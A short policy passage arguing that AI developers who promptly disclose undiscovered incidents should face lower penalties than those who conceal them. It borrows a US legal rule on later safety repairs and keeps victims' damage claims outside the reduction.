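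Courts and lawmakers could penalize companies less for disclosing safety problems while still punishing false assurances. US courts generally don't allow a later safety improvement as proof that a company was at fault, partly so that companies won't delay repairs. A similar rule for AI could reduce penalties when a developer promptly reports an incident that nobody else has discovered, and raise them when it conceals one. The reduction should not apply to victims' claims, or a developer could avoid paying for damage its agents caused by being the first to report it.
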